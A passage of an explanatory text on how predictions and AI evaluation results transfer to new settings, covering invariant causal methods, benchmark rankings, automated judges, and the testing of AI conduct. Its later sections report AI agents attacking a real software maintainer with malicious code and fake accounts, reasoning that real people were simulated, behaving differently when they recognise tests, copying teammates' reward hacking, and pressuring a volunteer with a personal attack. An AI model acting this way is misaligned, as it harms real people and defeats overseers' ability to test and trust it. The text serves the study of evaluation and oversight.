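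*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, uses this difference to find causes:

1. Take data from several environments, such as hospitals.
2. For every possible set of variables, test whether the distribution of $Y$ given those variables is the same in all the environments.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

If the tests use a 5 percent significance level, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every variable the method returns is a direct cause of $Y$. This guarantee requires that the environments don't change how $Y$ arises from its direct causes, and that unmeasured causes are unrelated to the measured ones and equally common in every environment. The environments must also differ enough for the method to find any causes. If patients at every hospital had the same distribution of exposure, severity would have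 the same distribution everywhere. The empty set would then pass, and the method would return nothing.

This approach needs a list of meaningful variables, which an image doesn't provide. *Invariant risk minimization*, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, learns the features as well. It looks for a function $\Phi$ that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor $w$ that is the best possible one for those features in every training environment at once:

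$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. In the hospital example, the best prediction from both variables is $(vX_1+X_2)/(v+1)$. Exposure and the test should get equal weights if $v=1$, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if $v=9$. No single $w$ is best at both hospitals, so $\Phi$ has to drop the test.

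The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty that is large when rescaling the predictions would reduce the error in some environment. The method can remove an unstable correlation only if it varies among the training environments. If every training photograph of a wolf has snow in it, the method cannot stop the model from using snow to identify wolves.

Some methods make the features look alike in source and target, rather than requiring a stable relationship between features and outcome. Cai and colleagues examined a popular method of this kind on satellite images. It reduced the loss from covariate shift but increased the loss from conditional shift, and was no better overall than ordinary training.

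### Do causal predictors transfer better?

In simulations, models that use only the causes of an outcome can predict it much better in a new environment than ordinary models can. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which an object's shape determines its label. The object's colour matches the label 98 percent of the time in training but only 2 percent of the time in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14 percent in the test, while the accuracy of a model that used only shape stayed near 85 percent.

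The idea has fared less well on real data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped invent invariant risk minimization, compared methods for unseen environments on standard image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that ordinary training, done carefully, did about as well as any of these methods.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. They sorted the features by whether each was plausibly a cause of the outcome. Models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the plausible causes, both in the environment they were trained on and in the new one. The models limited to plausible causes also lost at least as much accuracy in the new environment.

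The hospital example shows why the first result is compatible with the theory. With $v=1$ at the source, the best prediction is the average of exposure and the test result. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal model, which uses exposure alone. At another hospital, the same average has an error of $(1+v)/4$. With $v=2$, that is 0.75, still lower than the causal model's error. The causal model is more accurate only when $v$ is above 3, and at $v=9$ its error is 1, compared with 2.5 for the average. Causal models protect against large changes, and most of the changes in Nastl and Hardt's data may have been too small for causal models to predict better.

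The causal models probably lost as much accuracy as the others because some causes were missing from the data. For example, restricting the employment model to recorded causes wouldn't have helped in Maryland, where education was missing. Features other than the recorded causes may even make up for some of the missing information. The theory also has an overlap condition, because the proof in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) covers only values of the causal factors that occur in training.

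Nastl and Hardt report that their results hold when they change which features they classify as causes, which addresses another possible objection, that they misjudged the causes. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tested an invariance-based method against Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes. On four of six datasets, the method picked out more causes than random selection would. So such methods can find some causes in real data, but this is not evidence that their predictions transfer better.

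For tables of data, it therefore seems sensible to start with all the features and test the model on held-out sites. If a developer has a specific reason to expect a feature's relationship with the outcome to change, as with the rulers in photographs of moles, they should leave that feature out even if the test score falls.

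## From an AI system's test score to its performance in use

A hospital can test a predictive model on its own patients, but a firm choosing an AI system often starts with its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that somebody else chose. That score is an average over a particular mix of tasks, measured with particular tools, prompts and users.

Suppose a system succeeds on 95 percent of short tasks and 60 percent of long ones. On a test where 80 percent of the tasks are short, it scores $0.8\times95+0.2\times60=88$ percent. At a firm where only 30 percent of the tasks are short, it succeeds on $0.3\times95+0.7\times60=70.5$ percent. This is covariate shift, because the mix of tasks changes while the success rate on each kind stays the same. The firm could have forecast the lower figure by sorting a sample of its own tasks by length and reweighting the test results to match.

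As with reweighted trials, the forecast is less precise than the original score. If 20 of the test's 100 tasks are long, the standard error rises from about 3 points to about 8.

Suppose the firm's tools also differ from those in the test and lower success on long tasks to 45 percent. The system succeeds on $0.3\times95+0.7\times45=60$ percent of the firm's tasks. The further loss of 10.5 points is conditional shift. Reweighting the test results to the firm's mix of tasks still gives 70.5 percent, because nobody ran the test with the firm's tools.

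Prompts and users can have the same effect as tools. Test writers usually describe each task completely, while a customer may leave out something important. Some systems also act differently when tested.

It is often hard to find out the conditions under which a score was obtained. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5 percent in 52 percent of cases.

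### How well rankings carry over

A firm that has already decided to buy an AI system may only need to know which one is best. The test scores can then all be wrong, as long as they put the systems in the right order. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging benchmarks by their *predictive validity*, which they define as the correlation between systems' ranks on the test and their ranks on tasks outside it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

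The main example is a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents to help maintain industrial equipment. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so the public ranking could not separate many of them. Their hidden scores were also 11.3 points lower on average than their public scores, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use such an agent at all.

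Patel and colleagues also cite the Exgentic project, which found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Exgentic compared five agent designs and five models without customising them for each benchmark.

Rankings seem to carry over better when the tasks are similar. *AgentVQA* (2026) presents a benchmark of the visual skills that agents need. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.44 to 0.67 with those on three general benchmarks of charts, images and science questions. But the ranking of 12 models on its spatial planning tasks correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on an interactive benchmark of physical tasks. Some of the difference may be noise, because the comparisons with general benchmarks used samples of only 150 to 250 questions.

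Ndzomga (2026) reports the highest correlations in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, which tried to save money by running only part of a benchmark. Across eight agent benchmarks, the best selections of tasks ranked agents in almost the same order as the full set, even for later agents or ones built on unfamiliar software. They were worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining 90 percent of the variation in the easiest test and 65 percent for agents built on unfamiliar software. They explained 54 percent when Ndzomga split the agents at random, so a change of environment can't be the only reason for the drop. The rankings also agree partly because the selected tasks count towards the full score.

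A different grader can change how agents rank, even when the agents and tasks stay the same. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading 60 agents that repair software. About 87 percent of pairs of agents stayed in the same order, and the median agent moved by about three places. The researchers examined seven changes involving the top three places and traced four to agents that used the grader's output to choose between their own candidate repairs. Such an agent might do worse at a firm that has no grader.

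| What differed between the two rankings | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a benchmark and the whole of it | 0.90 to 0.96 | Ndzomga |
| Two benchmarks of similar spatial tasks | 0.90 | *AgentVQA* |
| Public and hidden tasks, planning | 0.69 | Patel and colleagues |
| A benchmark for agents and three general ones | 0.44 to 0.67 | *AgentVQA* |
| Six different agent benchmarks | 0.32 to 0.85 | Exgentic |
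| Public and hidden tasks, execution | −0.13 | Patel and colleagues |

These studies all compare one test with another, so they don't show how well any benchmark predicts performance at a firm. A high correlation is also easier to get when the systems vary widely in quality. In Ndzomga's hardest case, about one in ten pairs of agents was in the wrong order. Those pairs probably had similar scores, and a buyer choosing among the three best agents is comparing pairs like these.

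### Ranking models and ranking systems

An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. A firm that buys a complete agent needs a ranking of agents, but one that plans to put a model into its own scaffold needs a ranking of models, which is much harder to get from existing tests.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the reliability of both kinds of ranking on 22 benchmarks. Their measure is roughly the squared correlation between test scores and the average scores the same systems would get across all similar tasks and scaffolds. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, where only the tasks vary, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models.

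For a test with $t$ tasks and $s$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{t}+\dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{s}+\dfrac{V_{\text{noise}}}{ts}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance in general ability between models. $V_{\text{task}}$ measures how much better some models do on particular tasks, and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ measures how much better some do with particular scaffolds. $V_{\text{noise}}$ is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except $V_{\text{scaffold}}/s$.

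Suppose these variances are 1, 5, 1 and 3.3, in that order. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.61. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 25 tasks with four scaffolds also gives 0.67, with the same number of runs as the original test. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

The scaffold acts like a site-level variable. Nine of the benchmarks came from one leaderboard and had only two or three scaffolds each, which is as limiting as testing a training programme in only two or three towns. Varying the tasks also helps if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues caution that doing well on new benchmark-like tasks doesn't establish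 that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

### Predicting success on a single task

An average score does not show which tasks a system will fail. If a model gets 80 percent on a mathematics test, the best guess from that figure alone is that it has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, however easy or hard.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to do better by measuring what each task demands:

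1. A language model rates each task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the task is. One further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.
2. The researchers run the system they want to study on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks, and record which ones it gets right.
3. They train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict success from the ratings.
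4. For a new task, they obtain its ratings and read off the predicted chance of success.

For example, in one classic puzzle, the test-taker must predict where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. The puzzle might require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A system that is weak at understanding other minds would probably fail, even if it is excellent at mathematics.

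Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting the average score for every task.

| Tasks used for testing | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Typical error in predicted probability, demand ratings |
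|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points |

The fine-tuned model predicted success directly from the text of each question. It did equally well on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new benchmarks, perhaps because it had learned patterns specific to the benchmarks it was trained on.

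A firm could use the method to forecast an overall success rate by rating a sample of its own tasks and averaging the predictions. This is the outcome modelling from the earlier section on treatment effects, with demand ratings as $X$, and it has the same weaknesses. It needs overlap, and the researchers had very few tasks at the highest levels of demand. Predictions for OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models they studied, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while those for the older GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

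The ratings also describe only the task, not the tools the system uses. So in the example with short and long tasks, the method could at best forecast 70.5 percent, unless someone had also run the system with the firm's tools. The study used benchmark questions and models that are now old, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for current agents on jobs that take hours.

### Right once and right every time

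Most scores count how often a system succeeds on a single try. Two systems with the same score can differ in reliability. Suppose system A always fails on the same 3 percent of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while system B has a 3 percent chance of failing on any try. Both score 97 percent. If each gets four tries at every task, A succeeds all four times on 97 percent of tasks, but B does so on only about 89 percent ($0.97^4$).

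This difference affects how a firm should use A and B. Staff can learn which tasks not to give A. They can't do this with B, but they could run it several times and take the most common answer. On a job with 20 steps that must all succeed, B would finish correctly only 54 percent of the time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of reliability at Google. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, these five passed an average of 86 percent of families (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). They passed every family when one success in four tries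 was enough, so they mostly had the necessary abilities but did not always use them.

The gap between these two family scores was 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. Reweighting single-try scores would not reveal this gap, because estimating it requires repeated runs.

The 86 percent figure is an average over an unusual mix of tasks. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they chose prompts where a failure would look absurd. The best models are therefore probably more consistent than this on ordinary easy tasks. But 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a firm that needs a model to read photographs or diagrams has more reason to worry than a firm that uses one only for text.

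### Correcting an imperfect automated judge

Some tasks have no right answer to check against. To judge whether a chatbot's replies are helpful or offensive, developers ask people to rate them, which is slow and expensive. Developers can also use a language model to rate the replies, but its ratings may differ from people's. Professional raters may differ from the chatbot's users, and the conversations they rate may differ from the ones users have.

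Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two kinds of rating. They start with a source sample of conversations that people have rated, and a target sample from actual use that nobody has rated. The judge rates both, often after instructions to answer as a person of a certain age or background would. The estimated average human rating in the target is

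$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu(W_i,\hat Y_i)}_{\text{predicted ratings in the target}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\big[Y_j-\hat\mu(W_j,\hat Y_j)\big]}_{\text{correction from the source}}.$$

$W$ describes the conversation and the rater, $\hat Y$ is the judge's rating, and $Y$ is the human's. The model $\hat\mu$, trained on the source data, predicts $Y$ from $W$ and $\hat Y$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is how common such a conversation and rater are in the target relative to the source, divided by the chance that the rater finishes the rating. If half the raters don't finish rating a certain kind of conversation, the ratings from the other half count double.

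Suppose people rate a chatbot's replies at 80 out of 100 in simple conversations and 60 in complex ones. Simple conversations make up 80 percent of the source and 30 percent of the target, so the true average in the target is 66. Suppose also that the judge gives every reply 80 and that $\hat\mu$ equals the judge's score.

- The judge alone gives 80.
- The human ratings alone give 76, the average in the source.
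- Correcting the judge by its average error in the source, which is 4 points, also gives 76.
- With the right weights, the 20-point error in complex conversations counts for 70 percent of the correction instead of 20 percent. The correction is $-14$ and the estimate is 66.

As with the doubly robust estimators for treatment effects, the result is reliable if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. More precisely, the product of their two errors must shrink quickly enough as the samples grow. The judge can therefore be poor, but a good one makes $\hat\mu$ easier to train.

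The new method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average in 100 percent of trials on synthetic data, 93 percent on real conversations rated by GPT-5 instead of people, and 86 percent on real conversations rated by people. Intervals based on the judge's ratings alone never contained it, and those from a leading method that ignores the difference between source and target did in 40 to 66 percent of trials. The new method is clearly better, but its intervals were still too narrow on the most realistic data.

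The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same reply the same average rating in the source and the target. This is more plausible than most such assumptions because $W$ includes the chatbot's actual reply. If a change of tools makes the replies worse, the target sample includes those worse replies, and the method can lower its estimate. This adjustment requires that people in the source rated some similarly bad replies. The method also requires a sample from the target, so a developer can use it during a pilot but not before anyone has used the system.

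### Conversations without a fixed mix

Reweighting a test score to reflect actual use requires a definite mix of tasks to match. A firm that processes invoices can count them by type, but open-ended conversation may have no such mix. People can ask a chatbot about anything, and what they write next depends on its last reply, so a different chatbot would have different conversations. People also change what they ask as they learn what it can do. If there is no mix to describe in advance, a reweighted score looks more precise than it is.

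The best reply is to make a narrower claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) treats validity as belonging to a particular claim and a particular use. Its example is an AI system that detects an eye disease in retinal photographs. Good results on photographs support using the system for that task, but deciding whether it should guide referrals at a given clinic takes further evidence. Similarly, "this chatbot is helpful" doesn't specify what to measure, whereas "customers of this bank would have rated its replies in October at 66 on average" does. Testing the second claim doesn't require a list of every possible topic, because a random sample of October's conversations represents the mix of topics.

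This reply seems right for a system already in use, but it has limits. The estimate may be out of date by December, or as soon as the developer changes the model. The weights also depend on a summary of each conversation, since no two are identical. Guerdan and colleagues reduced each exchange to 15 numbers, and any relevant difference they don't capture is an unmeasured characteristic. A random sample can also miss rare failures. If none of 1,000 sampled conversations contains a dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 per million.

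Before release, a developer has no sample of actual use, but can report test results separately for each kind of conversation instead of as one average, along with the tools and prompts used. A bank and a school could then each apply their own weights to the same results, and either could decide that one bad result, such as on conversations about self-harm, matters more than any average.

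## AI behaviour that depends on the test setting

A system that lacks a skill in a test usually lacks it in use too. Conduct, such as honesty or following rules, is harder to predict from tests, because a system that follows a rule in every test may still be able to break it. The UK government's AI Security Institute calls testing whether models will misbehave when they get the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

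Suppose a firm tests an AI agent that pays invoices, and the agent never pays one without approval. The agent may have responded to signs of a test, such as made-up company names, and may treat the same invoice differently without them. This would be conditional shift caused by an unrecorded input. The test may also have included no case where the approver was away and a supplier was threatening to stop deliveries, in which case there is no overlap with the situation that matters most. If the agent worked alone in the test but works alongside other agents at the firm, it may copy them, which is interference between units.

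### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic calls the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

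Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" who were part of the exercise. If this mistake explained the attack, the incident would be weak evidence about how the model treats people it recognises as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation for UK AISI by replaying the incident:

1. They took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
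2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the replies from its tools, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

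With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The clarifications therefore changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition changed its behaviour a great deal. This makes an honest mistake about the target an unlikely explanation, but still a possible one, because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it relies on during a long task.

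Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many human developers also have such a file. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence that training caused the bias is indirect.

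Other models had similar problems. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three clearly acted against their own answers.

### How often models recognise a test

Two kinds of awareness bias a test of a model's conduct in opposite directions. *Simulation awareness* means recognising that the surroundings aren't real. A model that recognises this may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test can overstate misconduct. *Evaluation awareness*, as Järviniemi and colleagues use the term, means recognising that the test is about conduct. This can make the test understate misconduct, because the model may behave well only when its conduct is being examined.

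Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in 100 simulated hacking exercises that resembled the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its written reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
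| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in 2 percent of runs. UK AISI can't tell whether the improvement comes from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

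If analysts could easily measure whether a model recognises a test, they could treat recognition as another characteristic and reweight the results by it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs where it recognises a test and 21 percent of runs where it doesn't. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it misbehaves in $0.8\times1+0.2\times21=5$ percent of test runs. If it suspects a test 1 percent of the time in real use, the forecast rate of misbehaviour there is $0.01\times1+0.99\times21=20.8$ percent.

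Runs in which a model did not recognise the test can be hard to identify, and there may be too few of them. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of recognition. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly a test of conduct 45 percent of the time, but it did so in its written reasoning only 2 percent of the time. In all but about 33 of its 300 runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and those 33 may have been unusual in other ways.

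Removing the signs of a test is difficult too. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute ran in a sealed-off environment in early 2026. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

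### Tests built from real usage

A developer can also take records of real jobs that people have given an AI system, have the new model continue each one from some point, and count how often it misbehaves. The mix of jobs then matches past use, and the material contains fewer signs of a test because most of it is real.

OpenAI has tried to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment, using traffic from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Its September 2026 documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, gives a simulation awareness rate of 0.76 percent in internal use. This is a useful benchmark for realism, since the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol stated in UK AISI's exercises that its tool results were fabricated was about 30 times as high. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and may not count exactly the same statements.

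A forecast made by replaying past jobs with a new model still depends on some assumptions. Once the new model takes a different step from the old one, somebody has to simulate the replies of tools and users, which may bring back signs of a test. People also give a more capable model different jobs, and records of past use contain few examples of rare situations. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 jobs, replaying 100,000 will produce about ten cases, and chance alone will typically shift that count by about a third. Comparing the forecast with the rate of misbehaviour after release can show whether the method works for common faults, but success there is only weak evidence that it works for rare ones.

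### Agents that see one another's work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, so a correct solution would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

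In one experiment, Vaid planted cheats, labelled as accepted, in a record of teammates' work and varied the number of cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These effects are large, and a test of a single agent would miss them. But interference explains only part of the difference between working alone and working in a team. Even with no cheats in view, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44 percent of the time in a team, compared with 7 percent alone. Vaid traced a similar jump in another experiment to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence. That part of the difference is conditional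 shift, caused by the wording of the instructions.

Catching a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they arrived before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record labelled it as accepted.

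Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat. So whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems. It also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

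A developer can test one agent at a time while showing it other agents' work, as Vaid did. But to forecast the rate of cheating in a real team, the developer also needs to know how often that work will contain cheating, which depends on how the agents behave together.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Tests of conduct often find no misconduct. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models in simulated laboratory work. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing no misconduct is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a test that finds no misconduct in $n$ runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$.

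For Opus 5.5, which never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, this limit is 1 percent. But those runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If repeats of the same scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be 3 percent.

Both limits apply to scenarios that invite misconduct. To forecast the number of incidents in use, one also has to know how often such situations arise:

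$$\text{expected incidents}=M\times q\times r,$$

where $M$ is the number of jobs, $q$ is the share of jobs that offer an opportunity for misconduct, and $r$ is how often the model takes it. Suppose a firm runs 10 million jobs and one in 100,000 offers an opportunity. A model with $r=60$ percent would cause 60 incidents, and one with $r=1$ percent would cause one. If opportunities were ten times as common, both numbers would be ten times as large, and a test built around such opportunities would not reveal this.

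How often an AI system misbehaves can depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 120 million transcripts. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of runs. The models and the definitions of an incident differ, but the rates probably differ mainly because few of the transcripts offered a similar opportunity. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

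The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The model must take real opportunities as often as simulated ones, which fails if it recognises tests.
- The simulated opportunities must resemble the real ones. Both UK AISI and Anthropic ran these hacking tests without the safeguards in released products, so the results describe what a model attempts rather than what a protected product would do.
- Someone must detect the incidents. Anthropic's first search found only three of the four, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed an incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

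The expected number of incidents can be right even if agents influence one another, provided that $r$ includes that influence. But the incidents will then come in clusters. An average of 60 a year could mean 60 separate incidents every year, or 600 agents copying the same violation in one year out of ten and no incidents in the other nine.

A large deployment will also include situations worse than any in the test. Testers can try to estimate how much worse by extrapolating from each test prompt's chance of producing misconduct, if they can measure it. Suppose the highest chance is 1 in 100,000 among 100 randomly chosen prompts, and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. If every tenfold increase in the number of prompts continues to raise the highest chance tenfold, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing misconduct. This estimate assumes that the pattern continues far beyond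 the data and that prompts in use come from the same mix as those in the test. The second assumption fails if people deliberately look for prompts that cause misconduct.

### Why test conduct is still informative

Misconduct in a test is generally stronger evidence than good conduct, because it shows that a model will break a rule under at least some conditions, and those conditions may occur in use. Models can also call real situations simulated, which weakens the common reply that the model knew the test wasn't real. In July, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people, and OpenAI's figure of 0.76 percent suggests that models sometimes make similar statements during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

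Such tests seem able to show that a problem exists, but it is less clear how well they can predict its frequency. Mythos 5 behaved worst in the real incident and had the highest rate in the 100 simulated exercises, but UK AISI designed those exercises to resemble the incident. Rankings can also change with the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

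There is also some evidence from real use. Anthropic (2026), in a post about simulated misconduct, describes a real case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to the software library matplotlib, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that agents put pressure on people in ordinary use as well as in simulations.

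Good conduct is more informative when testers know why it happened. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero in UK AISI's exercises. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate might rise where attacks are easier. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly stated that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. That is a better sign, but its reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5's did. Testers could measure how much of Opus 5.5's restraint depends on suspecting a test by running the same exercises with more and fewer signs of one.

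## Estimating how wrong a transferred prediction could be

A planner has to judge how wrong a forecast might be from existing data, because they can't vary a target city the way testers can vary the signs of a test. Without outcomes from the target city, the planner can use those data to detect covariate shift but not conditional shift.

In the source, the earlier course raises young people's scores by 10 points and old people's by 2. Two target towns are each 30 percent young. In one, the subgroup effects are the same as in the source, so the average effect is 4.4 points. In the other, the course displaces better lessons and lowers young people's scores by 10 points and old people's by 2, so the average effect is −4.4. The trial data and the mix of residents are the same for both towns, so any method that uses only these must give both the same forecast. However large the trial is, that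 forecast will be off by at least 4.4 points in at least one town, and an interval that contains both true effects must be at least 8.8 points wide.

The effect in the second town could also have been −20, so no interval is reliable without a further assumption, and each method below adds one.
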